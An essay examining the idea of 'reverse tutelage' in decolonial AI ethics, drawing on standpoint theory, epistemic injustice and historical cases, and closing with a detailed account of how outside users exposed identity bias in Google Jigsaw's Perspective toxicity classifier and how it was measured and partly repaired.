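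Documentation, the second mode, means writing down what a dataset or a system takes for granted. A datasheet records what a dataset contains and what it lacks, and a model card does a similar job for a finished model. The developer usually writes both, but a written claim gives outsiders something specific to dispute. A grower who reads that a sowing model was trained only on data from irrigated farms knows what to put in her letter. Mohamed and colleagues cite one case in which developers did learn from users, who exposed the limits of a model that scored comments for toxicity. Later releases brought documented improvements.

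In design, the last of the modes, outsiders who will live with a system or policy help to shape it while developers or officials are still planning it. The paper's examples include professional guidelines, the Diverse Voices method for consulting panels on technology policy, a Seattle project on algorithmic accountability, and citizens' juries. Not all of these would teach a developer much. The paper recommends citizens' juries for the insight they give into the public's understanding of AI, which sounds more like testing the public than learning from it.

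The paper concedes that "a critical viewpoint may not have been the driver of these solutions". It gathered existing practices under a new name, so any success those practices had cannot show that the idea is a good guide for developers. It can still show that outsiders taught developers something, as the sepoys of 1857 taught the British without a theory of educating them.

### From revolt to consultation

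Mohamed and colleagues give Gopal's history only a few sentences. They credit colonised peoples with changing opinion at the centre through "insurgence, activism and organisation", and add that the metropole "often took lessons from the periphery". This is a broader claim than Gopal's, which covered only sections of the metropole. Their own three modes, dialogue, documentation and design, leave out insurgence. Dialogue and design need the centre's cooperation, and the centre has to write most of the documentation, so it is now expected to seek out people to learn from.

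The obvious benefit is that developers can learn from people far away without anyone first being flogged or shot, as happened in the empire before London paid attention. Developers are also better placed to act than Gopal's dissenters, most of whom had no share in governing the empire. A developer who learns that a model is wrong may be able to change it within weeks.

The drawback of letting a company pick its own teachers is that it is unlikely to ask them whether it should be running the system at all, a question many anticolonial rebels were asking about the empire. In the projects that Delgado and colleagues examined, participants never had the option of ruling out AI.

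Other parts of the 2020 paper do include conflict. They discuss technologies that communities have built to escape the control of states and corporations, and call for people to have ways to "contest, redress and reverse" what a system does. Png later gave conflict a larger place in *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), which argues that people from the Global South should challenge the institutions that govern AI as well as advise them. One of her examples is Kenya, where the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took legal action against the government's national identity system, arguing that it violated constitutional rights to privacy and equality. Such a lawsuit is closer than a workshop to the revolts Gopal describes, because the people affected decide when to act and what to complain about.

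### Mollema's objection and his remedy

Mollema's worry about Western beneficence applies most strongly to teaching by invitation. He notes that reverse tutelage closely resembles mid-twentieth-century economic theories that divided the world into metropole and periphery. If a Northern company "allows" the South to take part, the company still controls the invitation and can take credit for being generous.

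Png makes the point more harshly, drawing on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who held that oppressors can go on being generous only if injustice continues. She also describes a "paradox of participation", in which an institution can include people in proportion to their numbers while the harms they suffer persist. Mohamed and Isaac had become wary too. They co-wrote a 2022 paper, led by Abeba Birhane, from which Mollema takes several warnings, including that industry can co-opt participation and that participation cannot replace democratic decisions.

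Mollema's remedy is to treat reverse tutelage as an exchange between whoever dominates through AI and any affected social group, wherever it lives. He argues that there are "Souths" inside the North. In Los Angeles, for example, the police use surveillance software that disproportionately targets Black and Latino residents. It draws mostly on records of past police encounters, which already reflected ethnic profiling, so each round of policing produces the data used to justify the next. Mollema suggests that such groups could push back through the people's councils proposed by the critic Dan McQuillan, in which workers or civilians affected by a particular AI system would organise against it.

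This deals with the geography of the problem better than with the condescension. Police and residents who live in the same city are not divided into a generous North and a grateful South. But a police department or a welfare office can still show the condescension Mollema objects to when it "allows" a neighbourhood to take part.

The remedy may also leave reverse tutelage as just a grander name for participation, since the periphery could then be any affected group.

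Reverse tutelage remains distinct from participation if its definition requires both that the centre changes and that the teachers have little say. Participation is not sufficient for it, since the residents who raised their hands in New Haven participated but taught the officials nothing. It is also not necessary, since John Bruce Norton regarded the Indian rebels of 1857 as teachers although they took part in no arrangement of his.

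Not every participant who changes a system is at the periphery, either. A bank that helps a supplier test fraud-detection software may well get the software changed, but the bank has power over the supplier because it can cancel the contract. Mollema keeps the condition that the teachers have little power, since he still has a dominator on one side of the exchange. He is less clear that the centre must change. He defines reverse tutelage as the periphery tutoring the centre on how to develop and use AI, which could happen without the centre learning anything. If the centre didn't have to change, the term would cover little more than participation by people with little power.

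Two problems remain even when both conditions are met. Colonial history explains less once the periphery includes anyone with little say, and in some cases the word "decolonial" will add nothing. Reverse tutelage also becomes awkward to use as a tactic, because a company can convene a panel but finds out only afterwards whether the panel changed its mind. Mohamed and colleagues write as if developers could set up reverse tutelage directly, but developers can only create an opportunity for it.

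### Is "centre and periphery" too crude?

Another objection is that "centre" and "periphery" are too crude to describe anyone's real position. Mohamed and colleagues largely accept this. They reply that the pair is an interpretive model, which people should use alongside other methods such as economic analysis and Edward Said's "contrapuntal" reading, which sets the accounts of rulers and ruled side by side. They also ask practitioners to have a "double vision", identifying centres and peripheries while trying to undo the division between them.

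India can count as either periphery or core. At the G20 in 2019, its government objected to an agreement that it thought neglected its interests, but to Samira in Gujarat, that government is the centre. Arora proposes treating core and periphery as "moving targets", since Chinese internet firms now compete with the old colonial powers in Africa, and some elites in former colonies have imposed racial hierarchies of their own.

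Png goes further and questions whether the Global South is peripheral at all. Its workers label the data, its mines supply minerals for the hardware, and its governments have shaped international norms more than most histories record. But the South's share of the decisions is much smaller than its contribution. By the figures Png cites, Europe and North America account for 58% of AI policy and governance frameworks, and Africa for 1.4%.

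The pair therefore works best when applied to a single decision, to ask who could make it and who had to live with it. Used that way, it does not place India, or anyone else, permanently on one side.

### Use of the term since 2020

The phrase has rarely been used since. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute repeats it in a summary of the 2020 paper. Mollema, in 2024, seems to be the only later writer to have examined it as an idea in its own right, and he gives it only part of a section on participation.

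The Data Ethics Club discussed the paper in March 2024. According to Jessica Woodgate's summary of the meeting, members liked metropole and periphery as a description of global power but doubted that they had the time or standing to carry out the paper's tactics. They thought that an academic who spends too long doing things properly falls behind less scrupulous rivals, and that a product manager in industry may be in charge of a single button. They wanted some regulation from above. Their doubts matter for reverse tutelage because a developer who learns something from outsiders still needs the authority to act on it.

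Png herself does not use the phrase "reverse tutelage" in her 2022 article. She prefers "co-governance", which aims to shift power towards the communities affected. This is more ambitious than teaching, because people who share in a decision do not have to rely on others having learned from them.

Other writers also criticise the centre but look for ways to depend on it less. In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2023) uses "metropole" for powerful model providers that treat their own Western ethics as universally correct. He wants models to be open enough for communities to alter. Jacaranda Health, for example, took the open model Llama 2, trained it further on 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Kiswahili, and tuned it to answer questions about health, farming and other local matters in East Africa. Jacaranda did not have to persuade Meta, Llama's developer, to make these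 changes.

Data & Society's *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa* reports a similar demand from African practitioners and ethicists, who want communities to develop AI on their own terms. Stanford HAI recounts that Sabelo Mhlambi and other scholars drafted the Decolonial AI Manyfesto, which also makes this demand. Mollema quotes the Manyfesto's hope that marginalised communities will "decide and build their own dignified socio-technical futures". For people with that aim, teaching a foreign company is secondary at best, which may be one reason the phrase never caught on among them.

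Recent work on involving outsiders mostly uses the older vocabulary of participation and co-design. *Participatory AI* (2025) starts from the principle that people are "experts in their own practices" and proposes that they help write a system's goals, guardrails and evaluation criteria. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) draws on decolonial theory to design tools for auditing AI with educators in Hawaiʻi. *Beyond Bias* (2026) discusses workshops that the Goethe-Institut in New Delhi supported. It expresses the hope that communities will become "active co-creators of AI", but acknowledges unresolved tensions over ownership, labour and consent.

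These projects pursue much of what Mohamed and colleagues wanted, but they don't use the word "reverse", which is a reminder that the centre had expected to do the teaching. One participant in the *Beyond Bias* workshops compared the work to "wielding a machete through the jungle of AI bias with fellow explorers", an image from the literature of colonial exploration.

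## Why people far from the developers may know what developers miss

Reverse tutelage makes sense only if people far from the developers know something the developers do not. One reason they might is simple arithmetic.

Suppose that 5% of a product's users belong to a group for whom it fails 30% of the time, while for everyone else it fails 3% of the time. If everyone uses it equally often, the overall error rate is

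0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 3% = 1.5% + 2.85% = 4.35%.

If engineers halve the group's error rate to 15%, a developer who watches the average sees it fall by only three quarters of a percentage point, to 3.6%. The engineers could lower the average by the same amount by cutting everyone else's error rate from 3% to about 2.2%, which may well be easier.

To people in the group, the product is broken. If errors are independent, someone in the group has about a 3% chance of getting through ten uses without an error, compared with 74% for anybody else. The group finds the fault in its first week, but a developer who looks only at the average may never notice it. The overall error rate can even fall without the product improving. If half the group gives up on the product, the rate drops to 3.69%, almost as low as if the engineers had halved the group's errors.

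A developer can avoid this trap by calculating the error rate for each group separately, as outside auditors of AI products have done. But somebody has to know which groups to compare. The London company with the sowing app would have no reason to check its error rate separately in valleys where the first rain is a false start until a grower told it such valleys exist.

### Standpoint theory

The arithmetic explains why an affected group may notice a fault first. Standpoint theory makes a larger claim, that people with little power can understand some things better than the people above them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the theory to the Marxist idea of the standpoint of the proletariat, which feminist thinkers including Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding extended to women. Hartsock argued in 1983 that the work women did, including raising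 children, could give them a view of social relations that men's position tended to hide. Harding argued that scholars who start from the lives of marginalised people should reach accounts that are "less false".

Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, uses Barbara Neely's novel *Blanche on the Lam* to show how a low social position can help someone know more. Blanche is a black domestic worker who solves a murder in the rich white household that employs her. The family talks in front of her as if she weren't there, and she empties their bins, so she comes across evidence that they hide from their equals. Her living depends on judging their characters, so she has had a lot of practice. She can check her guesses with other domestic workers, and she has no stake in the family's flattering view of itself. Blanche is right because the novelist made her so, but her advantages are ordinary reasons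 for knowing more and don't require a special kind of mind.

Wylie distinguishes a social location from a standpoint. A location is a person's place in a system of power, which affects what she experiences and what she has the concepts to describe. A standpoint is a critical understanding of how that place affects what she and others know, and people have to work to develop it. Wylie reports that everyone in the debate rejects the idea that oppressed people automatically know better. A grower who loses her seedlings has a location, but she and her neighbours begin to develop a standpoint if they compare their losses and work out that the company is treating the first heavy rain as the start of the season.

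Location alone can still help people notice what others miss. Nearly half of the people at the first "Archaeology of Gender" conference, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism. Wylie nonetheless credits researchers in this area, most of them women in a strongly masculine discipline, with raising questions about gender that archaeologists had neglected. A developer can therefore learn from a user who reports a fault but has no theory about power.

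If people achieve a standpoint by effort, people outside the group can achieve it too. In *That's Above My Paygrade*, Tilton (2024) argues that men can achieve feminist standpoints and that white people can achieve black feminist ones. Reverse tutelage depends on something like this being true, because a group cannot teach developers what only its own members could ever grasp.

The political theorist Susan Hekman objected that standpoint theorists never explain why research that starts from oppressed people's lives should be more objective. Wylie replies by giving up any general ranking of who knows better. She counts a claim as more objective when it does well on familiar tests, such as fitting the local evidence closely, holding up in new settings and agreeing with well-established knowledge. No claim can do best on every test, so the problem determines which tests matter most. This modest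 version of the theory seems right for technology, because it gives a developer reason to seek out a grower's claim about rain and then check it like any other.

### Being believed and being heard

What people far from the developers know is of little use if listeners discount it. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term testimonial injustice for cases where a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about her identity. Her main example is the trial of Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where prejudice keeps a white jury in Alabama from believing a black man's true account. An honest mistake about someone's reliability does not count. Fricker also describes hermeneutical injustice, in which people struggle to explain an experience because their society has no concept for it. Women who were sexually harassed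 before the term existed faced this difficulty, and a user whose problem fits none of the categories on a complaint form faces a minor version of it.

In *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988), the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak doubted that the subaltern, people so cut off from power that they have no recognised way to address it, could be heard at all. She tells of Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who hanged herself in Calcutta in 1926. Bhaduri belonged to a group fighting for Indian independence and had been unable to carry out an assassination. She knew people would blame an illicit pregnancy, so she waited until she was menstruating. Decades later, her own relatives still told Spivak that she had killed herself over a love affair. Spivak concluded that the subaltern "cannot speak", and later explained that by speech she meant an exchange, which fails if nobody listens.

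Her doubt implies a limit on what any company can learn by inviting comments. People who can write to the company in its language and through its form are not among the least powerful. The labourers whom the valley's growers hire may have no way to complain at all, so the company cannot assume from their silence that they are satisfied.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* draws on interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where thunderstorms in May 1986 washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto the hills. Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the fallout as negligible. Then, on 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, giving assurances that the ban would last about three weeks. After three weeks, it extended the ban indefinitely.

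Scientists had based their forecast on clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot take it up. The Cumbrian hills have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept absorbing it and the lambs kept eating the grass. The farmers did not know this chemistry either, but they knew sheep farming. Experts told them to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley pasture until the levels fell. One farmer said there was so little of that pasture that it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Some farmers who waited as advised lost their compensation because they had not sold their lambs in time.

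Scientists also tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would protect grazing sheep. They spread it at different concentrations on fenced plots and compared the sheep on each plot with sheep on untreated land. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would lose condition if fenced in, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given. This is unusually good evidence that outsiders knew something the experts had missed, because the farmers made a specific prediction and it came true.

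The farmers were less accurate about where the caesium came from. Many suspected Sellafield, the nuclear complex nearby, where a fire in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same hills, and some blamed it for all of the contamination. Scientists ruled Sellafield out by comparing the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which is about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

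Fricker's idea fits this case only loosely, because Wynne puts more weight on the form of the farmers' knowledge than on prejudice about who they were. The farmers passed their knowledge on by word of mouth and apprenticeship, but the scientists recognised only standardised, written knowledge.

Relations improved slowly. Nisbet (2026) reports in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that farmers came to help the monitoring teams measure their sheep and discussed the readings with them. The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, after 26 years. By then the Food Standards Agency had stopped treating 1,000 becquerels of caesium per kilogram of meat as the line between safe and unsafe lamb. Instead, it estimated the radiation dose to people who ate the lamb, which was at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1. Farmers had kept asking when the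 restrictions would end, but the new measure came mainly from international guidance on radiation. Their experience had a clearer effect on planning for future accidents. In 1997, on the recommendation of government-funded scientists, a standing group began to bring farming unions, consumer groups and retailers into that planning. Nisbet's account is an insider's, since she co-wrote research on managing the restricted farms.

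### AIDS activists and drug trials

AIDS activists in the United States got much further. Terry Sutton wanted to join a trial of a drug he hoped would stop a viral infection from blinding him. The researchers excluded him because he had already taken another drug for the condition, which might have biased their results. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) quotes his complaint that the demand for clean data "punishes people for trying to treat early". Sutton's roommate had decided to put off treatment so he would still qualify for a better trial later.

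The activists knew how patients were responding to such rules. Some patients lied to get into trials, and others secretly took other medicines once they were in. Some trials could not recruit enough people because the treatment they offered was so unattractive. So the rules that researchers had written to produce clean data were helping to make the data messy. Researchers could have worked this out, but patients and their friends saw it directly.

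The activists learned medicine so that researchers would listen to them. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he did not understand, and his list grew into a fifty-page glossary for fellow members of the protest group ACT UP. The activists also joined an existing dispute among doctors about clinical trials. Alvan Feinstein of Yale had contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups of patients, with "pragmatic" ones, which allow for the messiness of ordinary medical practice. The activists argued for pragmatic trials and found allies among statisticians and ethicists.

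Activists won broader entry criteria for trials, more varied groups of patients, and permission for patients to take other medicines during a trial. They also became full voting members of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) committees that oversee AIDS drug development.

The changes may have come from activists' pressure as well as their advice. More than 1,000 people protested at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1988, and again at the NIH in 1990. Activists also had leverage because researchers needed patients to enrol in their trials and follow the rules. They often combined pressure with advice. In *Impure Science*, Epstein (1996) describes a protest at Harvard Medical School where activists in hospital gowns and chains gave students a mock course outline, with questions about whether trial subjects were genuine volunteers. Pressure probably explains why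 officials gave activists a hearing, but it explains the content of the changes less well. An agency responding only to pressure might have offered more money or faster approvals, but it would have had little reason to rewrite the rule on other medicines unless someone had explained what was wrong with it.

### Borrowers in the M-Pesa pilot

M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile payment service, began as a way to repay small loans. *M-PESA* (Hughes and Lonie, 2007) is an account by the people who ran the project for Vodafone, the parent group of the Kenyan phone company Safaricom. In October 2005 they gave phones to nearly 500 clients of Faulu Kenya, a microfinance lender, to make their weekly repayments by text message. The phones came with a function for sending money to other users, but users also found uses for the system that nobody had planned.

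The M-Pesa pilot team watched transactions on screen and sent researchers to ask about those it could not explain. Some people deposited cash before a journey and withdrew it on arrival to protect it from robbers. Businesses kept money in M-Pesa overnight for safety. A woman whose husband had been robbed sent him his bus fare home. *The Safaricom M-PESA Pilot Test* (Cracknell, 2015), written for a consultancy that worked on the pilot, also describes staff following up unusual transactions with customers. Most of these uses were rare, so an average would have hidden them.

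Loan repayment, meanwhile, was going badly for the lender, Faulu. Some clients still paid in cash, so it had to reconcile two sets of records, and clients who could pay by phone stopped coming to its group meetings. For the national launch in March 2007, Safaricom left out loan repayment and advertised the service with the slogan "Send Money Home". Over 20,000 customers registered in the first month.

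The users may not have been the only source of the idea of sending money by phone. Cracknell adds that the shops handling the cash could not have earned enough from loan repayments alone, so Safaricom had a commercial reason to look for something else. The slogan came out of a workshop with Safaricom's commercial team. Hughes and Lonie mention that practically every Kenyan Lonie worked with sent money to relatives up country, so her colleagues could have suggested the idea without any pilot. The pilot did give the company evidence that customers would trust a phone with their money, and it changed the product before most people used it.

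The users had no share in the decision, but they taught the company by using the phones. Safaricom could learn from them without much embarrassment and stood to earn a fee on each transfer, whereas the scientists in Cumbria would have had to admit a mistake in public. That difference may explain more about who learned than any difference in how well the farmers and the borrowers taught.

### The cost of teaching

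People who teach the powerful are usually unpaid. Berenstain (2016) uses the term in her title, *Epistemic Exploitation*, for cases where privileged people compel marginalised people to educate them about their oppression. This unpaid work is often painful and takes time that the teachers could have spent on their own projects. Refusing can also harm them. In her example, a white stranger touches a black woman's hair, the woman objects, and a white acquaintance asks why she was so rude. She can explain the history behind her objection when she is tired, or say nothing and risk looking like the stereotype of an angry black woman.

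Berenstain's objection applies even when the listener learns and becomes an ally, because the teacher has still borne the burden of educating him. This is awkward for reverse tutelage, where a case counts as a success when the centre changes. But she exempts people who freely choose to teach, so a developer could answer much of the objection by reading what a group has already published, paying for anything more and accepting a refusal.

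Refusing to help can be hard. In an essay for Philosophie InDebate, the philosopher Blas Radi calls it "epistemic extortion" when institutions ask trans groups to help with projects that will affect them and will go ahead with or without their help. A group that declines saves time but loses its chance to prevent a mistake. The AIDS activists chose to teach, but many of them expected to die if they did not.

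In *Epistemic Entrapment*, Neal (2018) agrees that Berenstain has identified habits of inquiry to avoid, but objects that her account creates further barriers. Berenstain gives developers strong reasons to change how they ask, but a developer who used her argument as an excuse to stop asking would leave the people who went unasked worse off, still using a product that fails them 30% of the time.

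### Who gets into the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò worries instead about who does the teaching. In *Elite Capture* (2022), he criticises the habit of deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group is present. Schools, employers and border authorities have already selected who gets into a seminar or a boardroom, and those who do are seldom the worst off. In his experience, people who talk of listening to "the most affected" turn to a professor like him rather than call a refugee camp.

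The AIDS movement supports his point. Epstein reports that the leading treatment activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. One activist who later went to medical school said, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." As some of them became experts, they grew closer to the researchers, and a few came to accept the stricter trials they had once attacked. Other activists accused them of losing touch with the people they spoke for.

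But an unrepresentative adviser can still be right about the facts. A report that patients were secretly taking other medicines could be true whatever the class or colour of the person who made it. The activists also campaigned for trials to admit women, drug users and ethnic minorities, most of whom had no seat on any committee. Táíwò's objection has more force when an adviser claims to know what a whole group wants, because a company cannot check that claim without asking the rest of the group.

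Táíwò would rather people focus on solving the problem than on the etiquette of who speaks. He gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where residents complained about their tap water without result, then worked with outside scientists to show that it contained lead.

### Knowing a harm and knowing its remedy

People who suffer a harm may not know what causes it or how to end it. Wylie takes this point from the philosopher Uma Narayan, who argued that oppression often denies people the education they would need to explain it. Workers in a Mexican border factory know how managers speed up the line, but may not know why the owners moved the factory there from West Virginia or what would stop them from moving it again. Similarly, someone whose app fails three times in ten cannot tell from using it whether the training data or the microphone is to blame.

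This is a good reason for developers not to leave the whole repair to the people who reported the fault, but developers should still listen to them, because people who cannot design a remedy can often tell that one will fail. In 1997, scientists asked the hill farmers and other interested groups about alternatives to testing every sheep. One was to dose the animals with Prussian blue, a compound that stops the gut from absorbing caesium, which farmers were unlikely to have thought of themselves. But Nisbet recounts that the farmers and the other groups rejected many of the proposals, partly because customers paid extra for hill lamb, believing it was natural.

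## Complaints and audits after release

Once a company has released an AI system, anyone with access can test it. Some people complain about what they find, and others publish an audit, which is a test by people outside the team that built the system. By then, the company can usually decide only what to repair.

The best-documented case is Perspective, a toxicity classifier that scores how likely readers are to find a text rude or abusive. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in February 2017, and newspapers including the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* used it to help moderate readers' comments. Mohamed and colleagues were referring to Perspective when they cited developers who learned from users.

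### The scores that people found

In August 2017, *Wired* published a map of toxic commenting across the United States, based on Perspective's scores for 92 million comments. Vermont ranked worst. Jessamyn West, a librarian there, typed in her own sentences to see what the software counted as toxic. According to Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017), she found that it penalised people for calling themselves black or gay. Of the sentences she tried about disabilities, "I am a woman who is deaf" scored worst.

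Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, list scores from that month on a scale from 0 to 1. "I am a man" scored 0.20, "I am a woman" 0.42, "I am a gay man" 0.57, "I am a white man" 0.66, "I am a black man" 0.80, and "I am a gay black woman" 0.87. A newspaper that held back every comment above 0.7 would have published all but the last two.

Other people were finding similar faults. The blog of ConceptNet, an open database of word meanings, had warned a month earlier that popular methods of language processing could easily produce a racist classifier. ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google* reported that "Hello, my name is Emily" scored 4% and the same sentence with "Shaniqua" scored 21%. A sentence calling Christianity a major world religion scored 37%, and one about Islam scored 66%. The AI Incident Database also lists a 2017 Infowars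 article accusing the tool of bias against conservatives and libertarians.

Jigsaw told Engadget that Perspective was "still a work in progress" and that it expected false positives, or harmless comments scored as toxic. Within a week, it similarly told Fortune that the technology would "naturally improve over time". In *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017), a person familiar with Jigsaw explained that phrases like West's tended to occur in comments full of swear words, and that Jigsaw was already changing its training data.

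### Why harmless sentences scored as toxic

Before releasing the model, Jigsaw tested it and audited the labels that human raters had given the training comments, according to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a lesson for developers. The model did well on its test data, but users still found the fault. A second audit of the training data then showed that most comments containing words for race, religion or gender were toxic, and that the raters had labelled them correctly. Abusive comments often name the group they target, and the training data had too few harmless comments with the same words for the model to learn that the words themselves were neutral.

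Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, give figures for one source of Jigsaw's data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in a sample from the same source were toxic. The share of comments with the word "gay" that were toxic was therefore roughly

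0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 = 0.576, or 58%.

On this data, a model that called every comment containing "gay" toxic would have been right more often than wrong.

By the same calculation, about 11% of comments containing "black" were toxic, hardly more than the average, since the word appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments. These overall frequencies cannot explain why "I am a black man" scored 0.80. The explanation probably lies in Perspective's training data from other forums and in the imbalances among short comments, which were worse.

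### Rebalancing the data

Dixon and colleagues, who all worked at Jigsaw, repaired the model by adding harmless text to its training data. For each word that appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments, they added enough harmless examples to bring its share of toxic comments down to the average for the whole dataset. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. They took the 4,620 examples they needed from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed would rarely be abusive. When they had 1,000 examples checked, 99.5% were harmless.

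They then compared three models: the original, the rebalanced one, and a control trained with 4,620 additional random passages from Wikipedia. They trained each model ten times. Rebalancing reduced the differences in false positive rates between identity words by about 29%. In the control, these differences grew by about 5%, so the improvement came from the choice of examples, not the extra text. The rebalanced model was almost as good as the original at ranking ordinary comments.

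The complaints may not have caused this work. The Dixon paper describes the fault without mentioning them, and Jigsaw's researchers could have found it on their own. But in its lesson for developers, Google credits users with uncovering the problem, and a documented reason of this kind ranks second as evidence of influence. Dixon and colleagues also built a test of 77,000 sentences from templates such as "I am a ⟨identity⟩ person, ask me anything", which closely resemble what West had been typing. The bad press could have influenced Jigsaw as much as the information in the complaints did, and nothing in the record shows how much each mattered.

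The people whom the model had misjudged did not supply the new examples, but Google did ask for their help in 2018, through Project Respect. Google's *Fairness matters* describes how the project collected statements such as "I'm gay and I'm proud to be out" at Pride events in Sydney, Auckland and San Francisco, for an open dataset that any developer could use in training. Google had already decided what the problem was and what help it wanted, and contributors could supply sentences but had no say over what counted as toxic.

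### Model cards

The Perspective case also became a worked example for model cards. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues observed that developers had learned of systematic errors in commercial models only after release, when the people affected reported them. The paper proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page card stating what the model is and is not for, what data its developers used and how well it performs for different groups.

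The card should also give results for combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues explain why with the case of Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired white women as secretaries and black men for the factory, but black women for neither. The judges reasoned that because it hired many women and many black people, it could not be discriminating against black women. A developer who tested "woman", "black" and "gay" separately could make the same mistake.

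Their card for Perspective compares versions 1 and 5. It shows that version 1 performed poorly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", consistent with users' reports, and that version 5 performed much better. The card also states that the model is not meant for fully automated moderation. That warning was overdue, since the ConceptNet blogger had complained in April 2018 that users got only a caution that could apply to any AI system.

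Mitchell and colleagues hoped that such cards would help developers find faults before release. A card can do this only for groups the developer thinks of testing. Perspective's card concentrates on sexual orientation, gender identity and race, so it would not have revealed the score for a deaf woman. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's accuracy also depends on the honesty of whoever writes it, and they recommend outside audits as well.

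### Measuring the repair

In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) measured the repair with BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative" area under the curve). This is the chance that a toxic text that does not mention a group gets a higher toxicity score than a harmless text that does.

Suppose two toxic texts score 0.6 and 0.9, and two harmless texts about the group score 0.87 and 0.2. The toxic text at 0.9 scores higher than both harmless texts, but the one at 0.6 scores higher than only the harmless text at 0.2. Three of the four toxic-harmless pairs are therefore in the right order, so the BPSN AUC is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that ordered the pairs at random would score about 0.5.

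Borkan and colleagues, also from Jigsaw, applied it to the first and sixth versions of Perspective's model, using the template sentences.

| Word in the harmless text | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Version 1 gave a harmless sentence containing the word "homosexual" a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it in more than half of pairs. By version 6, this happened in about one pair in eleven.

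These figures show that the model itself had changed by version 6, which helps to settle a dispute with the ConceptNet blogger. In an April 2018 update to the post, the blogger wrote that Jigsaw had lowered the scores in its online demonstration across the board and now labelled anything below a certain threshold "not toxic", without fundamentally changing the model. The blogger called this remedy "weak sauce". That account may well have been true of the demonstration at the time. But BPSN AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering them all together or hiding the low ones could hardly have moved "homosexual" from 0.43 to 0.91.

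The blogger was still right to be suspicious, since anyone who checked the repair by retyping a sentence into the demonstration could have mistaken a new label for a new model. The same update corrects the blogger's earlier claim that Perspective was built on word2vec, a method of representing words as numbers, though the blogger was right about the bias.

BPSN AUC can also be high when a model gives harmless sentences high toxicity scores. In version 1, the word "black" had a BPSN AUC of 0.99, while "I am a black man" had a toxicity score of 0.80. Both figures can be correct because the toxic template sentences scored even higher. A newspaper that hid everything scoring above 0.7 would still have hidden the harmless sentence.

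Borkan and colleagues therefore also compared harmless sentences with each other. They reported that a harmless sentence with "gay" in it scored higher than one without it in about 98% of pairs in version 1 and about 97% in version 6. The repair had moved harmless sentences about gay people below most abuse, but not level with other harmless sentences.

Results on real comments were weaker. Borkan and colleagues had raters label 1.8 million comments for toxicity, and 450,000 of those for the groups they mentioned. Version 6 did better for most groups on comments of under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of its new examples, but little had changed across comments of all lengths. It did not improve for black and Asian people even on the short comments, because Jigsaw had added no examples for them. The rebalancing therefore addressed only part of West's complaint, which had concerned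 race as well as sexuality.

### What outsiders found next

In 2020, Jiang and Vosoughi tested Perspective again and found clear improvement on the sentences that had caused the original embarrassment, but many errors elsewhere. They also collected tweets from about 3,000 users, whose age, race and gender paid workers had guessed from their profiles, and found statistically significant differences in scores by age and race. The guesses are a weak basis for those comparisons, and in a sample that large even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Their examples are more persuasive. "Oh shit! Is that a spider web?" scored 0.91, while a tweet that called immigrants "illegals" and "INVADERS" scored 0.47, because the model was chiefly detecting swearing. Jiang and Vosoughi concluded that technical fixes such as rebalancing act as "temporary patches" when the developer has never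 clearly defined "toxicity".

AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”* reports a test of 198 phrases in three languages that year. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32% for toxicity, against 3% for the same sentence with "a French man". A harmless comment by "a gay man" scored 5% in French, 30% in English and 71% in German, so the fix to the English model had not carried over to the German one. Google did not answer AlgorithmWatch's detailed questions.

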